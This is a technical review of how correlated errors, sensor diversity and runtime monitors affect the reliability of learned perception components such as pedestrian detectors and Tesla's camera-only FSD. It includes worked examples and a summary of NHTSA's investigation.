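*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures how often object detectors make the same errors. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. The table shows three of the 21 pairs. The last column, calculated from their published figures, compares each pair's shared errors with the most that could be expected if the two detectors erred independently, given their combined error rate.

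| Pair of detectors | Share of objects both got wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | At least 3.8 times |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | At least 2.6 times |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | At least 1.8 times |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n belong to the same family of designs, so adding YOLOv5n corrected few of YOLOv8n's errors. On its own, YOLOv8n got 19.4% of objects wrong. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of any pair, even though SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors that Nagao and Machida scored individually. But FCOS and SSD still shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. These figures are averages over the whole dataset, not results for each condition.

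Models that answer questions about images also tend to make errors together. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 of them and found that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models provided less information than three independent models would.

Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more often on wrong answers if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as capability rises. Both studies cover language models, so it is uncertain whether the trend applies to pedestrian detectors. If it does, improving each channel would reduce joint misses by less than the amount calculated by multiplying the channels'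 miss rates.

### Camera, lidar and radar in bad weather

Whether two sensors complement each other depends on the operating conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how each type of sensor degrades. Glare and sudden changes in light affect cameras, while fog and rain affect both cameras and lidar. Radar is largely immune to darkness and resilient in bad weather because it uses radio waves, but water or dust on the sensor can degrade it, and reflections can create ghost objects.

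Radar is therefore probably a better sensor than lidar to pair with a camera in fog. Heavy rain could still affect all three sensors, by scattering light and by leaving water on the radar's surface. Possenti and colleagues also cite studies in which temperature shifts the calibration of lidar and of radar, so these two could share a weakness in hot conditions. Their review is qualitative and does not give joint miss rates for a fault tree.

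### Reducing and measuring dependence

**Different sensing physics** can help even if the new sensor performs worse on average. Suppose the developer of the illustrative detector replaced the lidar with a radar that missed 1% of pedestrians in every condition. The radar's average miss rate would be five times the lidar's, so a developer who compared only averages would choose the lidar. But the radar's performance would not vary with the weather, so the covariance would be zero and joint misses would fall from 202 to 36 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about software, where two inferior but more diverse development methods can produce a safer pair of programs than the two best methods.

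**Separate training data** helps when a detector fails because it has seen too few examples. Two networks trained on the same images will share any gap in them. A second dataset removes this common cause only if it does not have the same gap, so two teams that both avoid driving in fog gain little. It would be better to assign one team to collect foggy images. Separate data cannot help where fog has removed the signal itself. Nagao and Machida varied the detectors' designs and the camera positions, so their results do not show how much separate data would reduce shared errors.

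**Dependence tests** do not make the channels safer, but they show how much credit redundancy deserves. Testers run both channels on the same encounters and count how often both miss. One common summary is error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) describes as a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which both channels are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if they were independent. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

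A low overall κ can make two channels look nearly independent when they are not. For the illustrative camera and lidar, κ is only 0.07 because each channel detects most of the pedestrians that the other misses, yet joint misses are 28 times as common as multiplying the overall miss rates predicts. If the channels are independent within each of the three conditions, κ is 0 in all three. Testing each condition separately would then justify multiplying the miss rates within that condition, but not multiplying the overall averages.

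Testers can measure joint misses in fog directly. Of 1,000 pedestrians in fog at night, both channels would miss about 20 if their misses were independent, and about 32 under the mixture of thin and dense fog described above.

Clear weather needs a different approach, because independence predicts only one joint miss in a million encounters. Testers can collect cases that the camera missed and check whether the lidar missed them too. About 100,000 encounters would provide 100 camera misses. If the lidar detected all 100 pedestrians, testers could be 95% confident that it misses less than 3% of those that the camera misses. Clear weather would then add at most about 25 joint misses per million pedestrians overall. Without such a test, clear weather could add as many as 840, more than four times the total of 202 calculated by assuming independence within each condition.

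## How can a system detect at run time that a learned component is unreliable?

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a component's input or output is trustworthy. One kind compares the outputs of two channels. If a car's lidar detects a pedestrian where its camera-based detector finds none, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down until they agree. Most monitors calculate a score, compare it with a threshold, and trigger a fallback if the score is on the wrong side. The fallback may be to discard the output, slow down, hand control to a person, or switch to a simpler and more cautious controller.

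### What monitors check

The simplest monitors compare external conditions with the ODD. The developer of the illustrative pedestrian detector might exclude night driving with visibility below 200 metres. The score is the visibility measured by a fog sensor, the threshold is 200 metres, and the fallback is to slow down and hand over to the driver. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers can verify and certify such monitors because most consist of explicit rules. An ODD monitor detects excluded conditions if the car has a sensor for them, but it cannot detect a weakness inside the ODD.

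Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an input differs from the data on which a model was trained. It can reveal sensor noise, unusual weather and new types of object. Detectors usually measure how far the input is from the training data and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 190 is 3.5 standard deviations away and would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 3. Developers often choose a threshold that accepts about 95% or 99% of familiar images. Other detectors use the network's activations. A box monitor, for example, stores the range of each activation during training and raises an alarm when a new activation falls outside it. After an alarm, a car can ignore its camera and rely on another sensor.

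A monitor can also use the model's own uncertainty, most simply its confidence in its answer. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with different neurons switched off at random, and measures how much the answers vary. If the confidence that a shape is a pedestrian ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 over ten runs, the car can assume someone is there and slow down. The developer can set the threshold for slowing down from the spread on images the network gets right. This method can reveal ambiguous images, but not errors the network repeats confidently in every run.

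A system can compare the component's output with that of another channel and flag any mismatch larger than the sensors' measurement errors can explain. The car can then act on the more cautious of the two outputs. In the illustrative example with a camera and lidar, the camera misses 359 pedestrians per 100,000, and this comparison would reveal 339 of them. The lidar also misses the other 20, almost all of them in fog. A system without a second channel can check the component's outputs against physical limits instead. For example, a pedestrian who appears to move 10 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart would be travelling at 360 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong.

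Some monitors check consistency over time. If the detector finds a pedestrian in four frames, misses them in the fifth and finds them again in the sixth, the monitor's score might be the number of missed frames. With a threshold of one or two, the car could keep the person's predicted position in memory and brake if necessary. This catches flickering detections and labels that change from frame to frame, but not a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame.

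### Outside the ODD, outside the training data, and wrong

An alarm from an ODD monitor or an OOD detector does not mean the component has made an error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences between being outside the ODD, being outside the training distribution and model error with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may barely cover it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that the images do cover, because of how the developer set up the training.

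*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. The table gives an example of each mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and errors, including some from the paper's experiments with image classifiers.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside the ODD, but in the training data | 36% of the training images in a runway dataset used by Dario and colleagues |
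| Inside the ODD, but outside the training data | A rare European road sign that the training images barely cover |
| Outside the training data, but right | A classifier with 94% accuracy on ordinary images still reached 80% after Guérin and colleagues brightened them |
| In the training data, but wrong | The same type of classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong |
| Outside the ODD, but right | The illustrative detector finds 80% of pedestrians in fog at night, even if its developer excludes fog |
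| Inside the ODD, but wrong | The illustrative detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather |

The brightened images also show that the boundary of the training data is unclear. Accuracy fell to 55% and then 38% as brightening increased, but nothing in the images marks the point at which they became unfamiliar. By contrast, it is easy to check whether the classifier is right on labelled test images.

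Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images and used two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images were pictures of new types of object, ordinary images with altered brightness or sharpness, or images that an attacker had changed to mislead the network. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. In at least half of the scenarios with new types of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

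Even these figures may be too favourable for ordinary operation, where unfamiliar images are rarer. Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every image of a new object wrong. If half the images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 17% of them, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

The experiments also compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on the aim. A box monitor was best at catching errors but not at recognising unfamiliar images. Setting the boxes using only training images that the network got right raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

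Later work accepts the distinction but still finds OOD detection useful. Hodge and colleagues agree that a system may handle an unfamiliar input safely, but point out that its safety case assumes an intended domain, so there is no guarantee outside it. An alarm can be useful even when the output is correct, because it warns that the test evidence may not apply. Guérin and two of the 2022 co-authors later worked with Dario on a framework that includes OOD detection alongside ODD monitoring and error detection. They use "OOD detection" only for checks on the input, and count monitors that use activations or outputs as error detectors.

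### Missed alarms, false alarms and warning time

A missed alarm occurs when the monitor accepts a wrong output, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. Warning time is the time between the alarm and the last moment when the fallback can still prevent harm. Hodge and colleagues recommend putting numbers in the requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

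A stricter threshold usually reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones. The table shows an invented monitor for the illustrative detector at two thresholds. In this example, within each condition, the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the detector misses the pedestrian. The last three columns are per 100,000 pedestrians.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Alarm rate: clear, ordinary night, fog at night | Misses caught | Missed alarms | False alarms |
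|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1%, 1%, 70% | 141 | 218 | 793 |
| Strict | 2%, 10%, 95% | 199 | 160 | 3,931 |

The strict threshold catches 58 more misses but causes 3,138 more false alarms, or 54 for each extra miss caught. Most of these false alarms come from clear weather and ordinary nights, which make up 99% of operation. They reduce availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job, which would fall to zero if the system avoided all missed alarms by stopping permanently.

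The right balance between false alarms and missed failures depends on the fallback. Many false alarms may be tolerable if the car only slows down a little, but if it stops on a motorway, every false alarm creates a new danger.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 25 metres to stop, and fog hides pedestrians until they are 45 metres away. The car must start braking within 20 metres, which it covers in 1.4 seconds, so a consistency monitor that needs two seconds of video cannot prevent a collision. Handing over to a driver takes more time. A fog sensor can raise the alarm before any pedestrian comes into view, so an ODD monitor is worth having even if other monitors are better at recognising errors.

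### A comparison on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used a public dataset of synthetic images. After removing training images outside the ODD, they trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The monitors worked as follows:

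- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the permitted limits for a landing approach.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training data.
- The error monitor was a box monitor on activations near the network's output, set using only correct detections.

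An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or placed its box too inaccurately. The box was accurate enough if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area that the two covered together. The detector was wrong in 20.2% of the images. (The reported recall of 78.1% implies at least 21.9%, since every image contained one runway, so the two figures do not quite match.)

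All columns in the table except the last are percentages of the whole test set. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
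| ODD and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught almost half of the errors. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. They caught errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted. On this test set, the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors, while the error monitor was almost twice as good as chance.

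The second experiment added simulated fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to the test images. The aircraft's position did not change, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degraded images. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor: errors caught, correct results rejected | Error monitor: errors caught, correct results rejected |
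|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9, 31.1 | 5.0, 7.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1, 66.6 | 8.0, 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0, 13.4 | 6.2, 10.8 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9, 67.9 | 3.9, 11.4 |

In heavy fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected 95% of the images. It could not distinguish the foggy images the detector would get wrong from the others. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but an airport with frequent fog would get little use from the system. With medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as with no corruption, although the detector's error rate had almost doubled. The four image properties it uses apparently did not reflect this kind of blur.

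The experiment used only synthetic images and one simple monitor of each type, so other monitors may do better. It also evaluated each image separately and did not measure warning time. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A monitor can be more useful if it estimates how likely an error is under the current conditions. An uncertainty wrapper does this from outside the model, without access to its activations. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe how it treats three sources of error. The model may have learned imperfectly, the input may be of poor quality, or someone may be using the model outside its intended scope. The developer builds a wrapper in four steps:

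1. Experts list factors that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
2. An algorithm builds a decision tree that uses these factors to divide the intended scope into areas with similar error rates. Each area is a leaf of the tree.
3. The developer estimates the error probability of each leaf from new data. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) specifies that these data must represent the intended scope and must not have helped to build the tree.
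4. During operation, the wrapper reads the factors, finds the matching leaf, and combines its error probability with the probability that the model is outside its scope. A satellite position, for example, can show whether a car has left the country for which the developer trained the model.

For the illustrative detector, a wrapper might have leaves for clear weather, ordinary night and fog at night, with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. If the fallback starts when the error probability is above 1%, the car slows down only in fog at night. Where data are scarce, the wrapper can add a safety margin by reporting the upper end of the confidence interval. With only 50 pedestrians tested in fog, that is about 34%, as calculated earlier.

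The estimates depend on the list of factors. Without fog on the list, all night driving would share one leaf with an estimate of 1.7%. The 1% threshold would then trigger the fallback during all night driving, which is 16% of operation. Raising the threshold to 2% would restore availability, but the car would no longer slow down in fog. A decision tree also has hard boundaries, so a small change in measured visibility can move the car to another leaf and change the estimate abruptly.

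Groß and colleagues extend wrappers to several images of the same traffic sign. Suppose three images have error probabilities of 20%, 10% and 30%. Multiplying them gives 0.6%, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest, 10%, favours overconfident estimates, while taking the highest, 30%, may trigger the fallback too often. Their wrapper instead builds a new decision tree that also uses the number of images seen so far, how often the model's predictions agree, the number of different predictions, and the certainty of each prediction.

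The test used 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images with nine simulated problems added, including rain, haze and a steamed-up lens. Historical weather data and street locations were used to choose realistic combinations of these problems. In these simulated conditions, combining images improved accuracy, and the additional factors improved the uncertainty estimates.

### From hazard analysis to a live confidence score

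A developer can also choose the conditions to monitor by starting from possible accidents. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself. They use a fault tree to trace the causes of one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and link each event in the tree to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. They then divide each condition into bands. The densest fog band, for example, has visibility below 60 metres.

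The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network with added variables for the completeness of the training data, the model's uncertainty and the quality of the tests. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions and the network calculates a confidence score. The calculation can account for unreliable sensors. If a fog sensor leaves a 50% probability of fog on a night drive, the expected miss rate of the illustrative detector is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or about 10%. An ODD monitor that must choose between "fog" and "no fog" would lose that probability.

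The score is only as good as the probabilities in the network, which initially come from experts. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure the completeness of the data by the share of samples that contain the relevant scenarios. This measure could give a rare condition a low score even if the developer had thousands of examples of it. They also use simulation results to refine the ODD boundaries automatically. One resulting rule, for fast driving in heavy rain, accepts fog values up to about 2,615 and rejects higher ones. If these values are visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, the rule accepts dense fog and rejects clear air, so an expert would need to check it.

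In a driving simulator, they change the weather and display the resulting confidence score. They do not report how well a low score predicts that the detector will miss a pedestrian.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

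Suppose a network labels patches of an image as "pedestrian" or "background". The developer sets aside 999 labelled patches that were not used in training, and gives each a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label. For a 90% guarantee, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, which might be 0.7. During operation, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the network gives a patch 0.4 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "background", the set contains both, and the car can slow down because it cannot rule out a pedestrian.

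In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted error probability of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee of conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the guarantee may fail when the data change, for instance if the developer calibrates in clear weather and the car then drives in fog.

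Even if the data do not change, the standard guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions. If 1% of the examples come from fog at night, a 99% guarantee can hold even if the set never contains the correct answer for those examples, as long as it always does for the rest.

A developer can get a guarantee for each condition by calibrating separately in each one. The car must recognise the condition during operation to select the right threshold, and each condition needs enough calibration examples. With fewer than 99 examples from fog at night, the method can guarantee 99% there only by including every possible label, which would trigger the fallback every time.

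The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With exactly 99 calibration examples and a 99% guarantee, there is a 37% chance that the developer's threshold will produce prediction sets that include the correct answer less than 99% of the time. This matters for rare conditions, which supply few calibration examples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a single predictor instead.

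For object detectors, conformal methods can add a margin around each reported box so that it is likely to enclose the whole object. This does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian and reports no box. A developer can instead calibrate the confidence threshold to limit the miss rate, but the limit holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated a threshold on clear-day data, for example, the limit did not hold at night.

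## Why do monitors miss silent and uneven degradation?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and needs constant driver supervision. A runtime monitor, the degradation detection system, has to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in which this monitor may have failed, with one death and one injury.

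### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and the estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. The upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

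The agency has not concluded that the monitor is defective. It still calls the defect "alleged" and says the available data "raise concerns" about both the original monitor and a later update. Tesla began developing that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla estimates that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

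Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result, and it is analysing six more recent incidents.

Even a complete list of crashes would not give the monitor's miss rate, because it would leave out the drives on which a timely warning prevented a crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, asks Tesla for the missing figures, including how often the monitor produced true and false positives and true and false negatives. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on driver alerts, false alarms and details of each crash.

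Much of Tesla's reply may not become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to withhold data on eight incidents because the data reveal how the company's software works. Digital Trends (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing in October.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the component's own camera loses the same information as the component. It can still check for signs of fog, such as low contrast, but these may be weakest across most of the image. In the optical model of fog described earlier, with β at 0.02 per metre, the road surface 10 metres ahead keeps 82% of its contrast, while a pedestrian 60 metres away keeps 30%. A monitor that measures average contrast over an image full of nearby road would register little change.

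A learned monitor can also have the same gaps in its training data as the component it monitors, and a test set from the same source will not reveal them. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test two versions of its monitor.

Another type of sensor can remove some of these blind spots. Tesla introduced its monitor in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents, so the title is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

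An ODD monitor compares conditions with the limits set in the ODD, so if the ODD sets no limit on visibility, fog alone will not trigger an alarm. Elon Musk has posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this is accurate. Outsiders cannot easily check what limits Tesla has set. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports a ruling that Tesla's crash narratives and software version data are confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the ODD data would cause harm.

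### High confidence and missing outputs

Confidence can stay high on a wrong output because of how networks calculate it. Many classifiers use the softmax function. For an image patch that is either "background" or "pedestrian", it gives

confidence in background = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − p)))

where b and p are the network's internal scores for the two labels. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 95%, and so do scores of −2 and −5, although the second pair may mean that the network found little evidence for either label. Since a pedestrian in fog can look like empty road, the network may be very confident that nobody is there.

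Many monitors for object detectors do not use this confidence, because they score only the boxes the detector reports. Suppose an image contains three cars and a pedestrian, and the detector reports only the cars, with confidences of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90. The average is 0.92 whether the detector narrowly rejected the pedestrian or did not respond to it at all.

A consistency monitor can flag a vehicle that FSD was tracking and then lost, but not one that FSD never detected. A monitor could instead record how far away other objects are when the detector first finds them. If cars are usually first detected at 120 metres but are now first detected at 40, something is probably wrong with the view, even if every reported box is correct. This works in traffic but not on an empty road, where the car may hit the first object it encounters.

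### Gradual changes

Some monitors compare each image with recent ones to adapt to a new road or time of day. If conditions worsen slowly, the recent images worsen too, so the difference stays small. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when contrast is 20% below its average over the last ten minutes, and thickening fog reduces contrast by 1% a minute. After 69 minutes, contrast has halved without ever being more than about 5% below the ten-minute average. A fixed reference, such as the contrast on a clear day, would trigger the alarm after about 22 minutes, but it would also cause more false alarms on roads that naturally have little contrast.

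Several small problems can also add up without any of them crossing a threshold. If dusk, thin fog and a dirty lens each remove 15% of the contrast, a monitor that checks each against a 20% limit raises no alarm, even though together they remove 39% (1 − 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

Drivers dislike cars that brake unnecessarily, so developers have a reason to keep thresholds high. NHTSA has asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system miss more real problems. The agency has not said that any update had that effect.

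### Alarms that come too late

A warning to the driver has to come earlier than an automatic response, because people take time to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, the monitor takes one second to recognise fog, and the driver then takes 2.5 seconds to start braking. The car covers 97 metres before it brakes and, at a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, another 55 metres before it stops. If the fog hides a stationary car until it is 100 metres away, an alarm that depends on the same view will be correct but too late to prevent a collision. At 70 km/h the car would stop within 95 metres, so a system that slows the car as visibility falls can give the driver enough time.

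NHTSA has asked Tesla to break this sequence into intervals: from when an obstruction comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD disengages. If a log records only whether an alert occurred, a warning half a second before impact would count as a success.

The form of the alert also affects the driver's reaction time. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency wants to know why, and what testing Tesla did. It has not linked the change to any of the nine crashes, though it says the drivers may not have known they had to intervene.

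### A monitor for the illustrative detector

Suppose the developer of the illustrative pedestrian detector adds a monitor that flags 95% of misses in clear weather and on ordinary nights, but only 30% in fog at night. The counts in the table are per 100,000 pedestrians.

| Condition (illustrative) | Misses | Share flagged | Unflagged misses | Unflagged miss rate | Share of unflagged misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
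| Clear | 84 | 95% | 4 | 0.005% | 3% |
| Ordinary night | 75 | 95% | 4 | 0.025% | 3% |
| Fog at night | 200 | 30% | 140 | 14% | 95% |
| All conditions | 359 | 59% | 148 | 0.15% | 100% |

The monitor flags 59% of misses overall. A developer who applied this average to fog would expect the detector to miss 8% of pedestrians there without a warning, but the true figure is 14%. A developer who had tested the monitor only in clear weather and on ordinary nights would expect 1% in fog.

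The monitor makes every condition safer, provided that its warnings come in time. But fog accounted for 56% of all misses before the developer added the monitor, and it accounts for 95% of the misses that the monitor doesn't flag. The miss rate was originally 200 times as high in fog as in clear weather, whereas the rate of unflagged misses is 2,800 times as high.

The table also shows that further work on the monitor would help most in fog. Raising the share of misses it flags there from 30% to 40% would eliminate 20 of the 148 unflagged misses, while making it perfect in clear weather and on ordinary nights would eliminate only 8.

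### Who benefits when a model abstains

A system that discards uncertain outputs can also widen the gap between groups of people. Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective classification. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The following invented example has two groups, and the smaller one provides 10% of the cases.

| Group (illustrative) | Accuracy without abstention | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of cases answered | Accuracy when answering |
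|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 90% | 80% | 20% | 74% | 97% |
| Smaller | 40% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Both | 85% | – | – | 71% | 93% |

Overall accuracy improves from 85% to 93%, but in the smaller group it drops from 40% to 25% because the model is more confident when it is wrong. This can happen when the model relies on a shortcut feature. People in this group also get fewer answers.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested models that abstain when their confidence is low. The five image and text datasets included chest X-rays in which a support device tended to accompany the disease. Abstention raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The paper also proves that, for a broad family of confidence distributions in two-class problems,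 abstaining raises accuracy on a group if the model starts out more than 50% accurate on it and lowers accuracy if the model starts below 50%.

Abstention improved accuracy for every group when the models had first been trained to perform about equally well on all of them. This training requires group labels in the training data, so it does not help a group that nobody has identified.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that the effect also occurs when a model predicts a number instead of a class, and proposed training methods to prevent it. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (2023) proposes a method for deciding when to abstain without letting any group's accuracy fall below its original level. Neither study covers pedestrian detectors, and a car that abstains must still slow down or hand over control. The studies do, however, give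 a reason to report both the abstention rate and the remaining error rate for each group and condition.

### Drift across a fleet

Operators can also look for degradation in data from the whole fleet. Drift detection compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch, usually using a statistical test, and needs no labels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several methods on image datasets altered in known ways. The best approach used a trained classifier to reduce each image to a few numbers, then tested whether the distribution of these numbers had changed.

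A small change in a rare condition is hard to detect this way. The commonly used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of images in each batch that fall below each value of a property such as brightness, then takes the largest difference. With n independent images in each batch, that difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n).

If the share of operation spent in fog at night doubles from 1% to 2%, the illustrative detector's average miss rate rises from 0.36% to 0.56%. But the true difference between the batches is at most 0.01 for any property, even one that separates fog perfectly from everything else. The test needs about 37,000 independent images per batch for a difference of 0.01 to be significant, and successive video frames are not independent.

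A large fleet can supply that many images, but then the test also reacts to harmless changes. With a million images in each batch, any difference above 0.002 is statistically significant, so a new delivery route could set off the alarm. If the cars can recognise fog, counting foggy drives is easier. About 2,300 independent drives in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%.

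Drift detection on the inputs cannot reveal that a software update has made the detector worse, because the images have not changed.

### Estimating performance without labels

The operator may therefore want to estimate the error rate itself, but labelling images from a whole fleet is expensive. The simplest estimate without labels uses the model's average confidence. If confidence matches accuracy, an average of 94% implies that about 6% of answers are wrong.

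*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a more accurate way to estimate a classifier's error rate on unlabelled data. The developer first uses labelled test data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of answers below it equals the known error rate. If the model gets 5% of the test images wrong, the threshold is set so that 5% of its confidences fall below it. If 8% of confidences fall below the same threshold in new, unlabelled data, the estimated error rate is 8%.

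Their method estimated accuracy better than earlier ones on many kinds of changed data. But they also proved that no method can work for every possible change, so each relies on assumptions about how the data have changed. They assume that more errors will produce more low-confidence answers. If fog makes a network confidently label pedestrians as background, the estimated error rate stays the same or falls.

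A second sensor can provide approximate labels. In the earlier example of a camera and a lidar, the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in fog at night and the lidar misses 10%. The operator can count how many of the pedestrians found by the lidar were missed by the camera. The camera's estimated miss rate is 20% if the two sensors fail independently within fog. If the camera misses everyone the lidar misses, the estimate is only 11%, because the count leaves out the people who are hardest to see.

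### Stable averages

A detector's average miss rate can stay the same while its performance in one condition gets worse, even if the operator has perfect labels. Suppose fog at night falls from 1% to 0.5% of operation in summer, while an update raises the illustrative detector's miss rate there from 20% to 40%. Fog at night still contributes 0.2 percentage points to the average, which stays at 0.36%.

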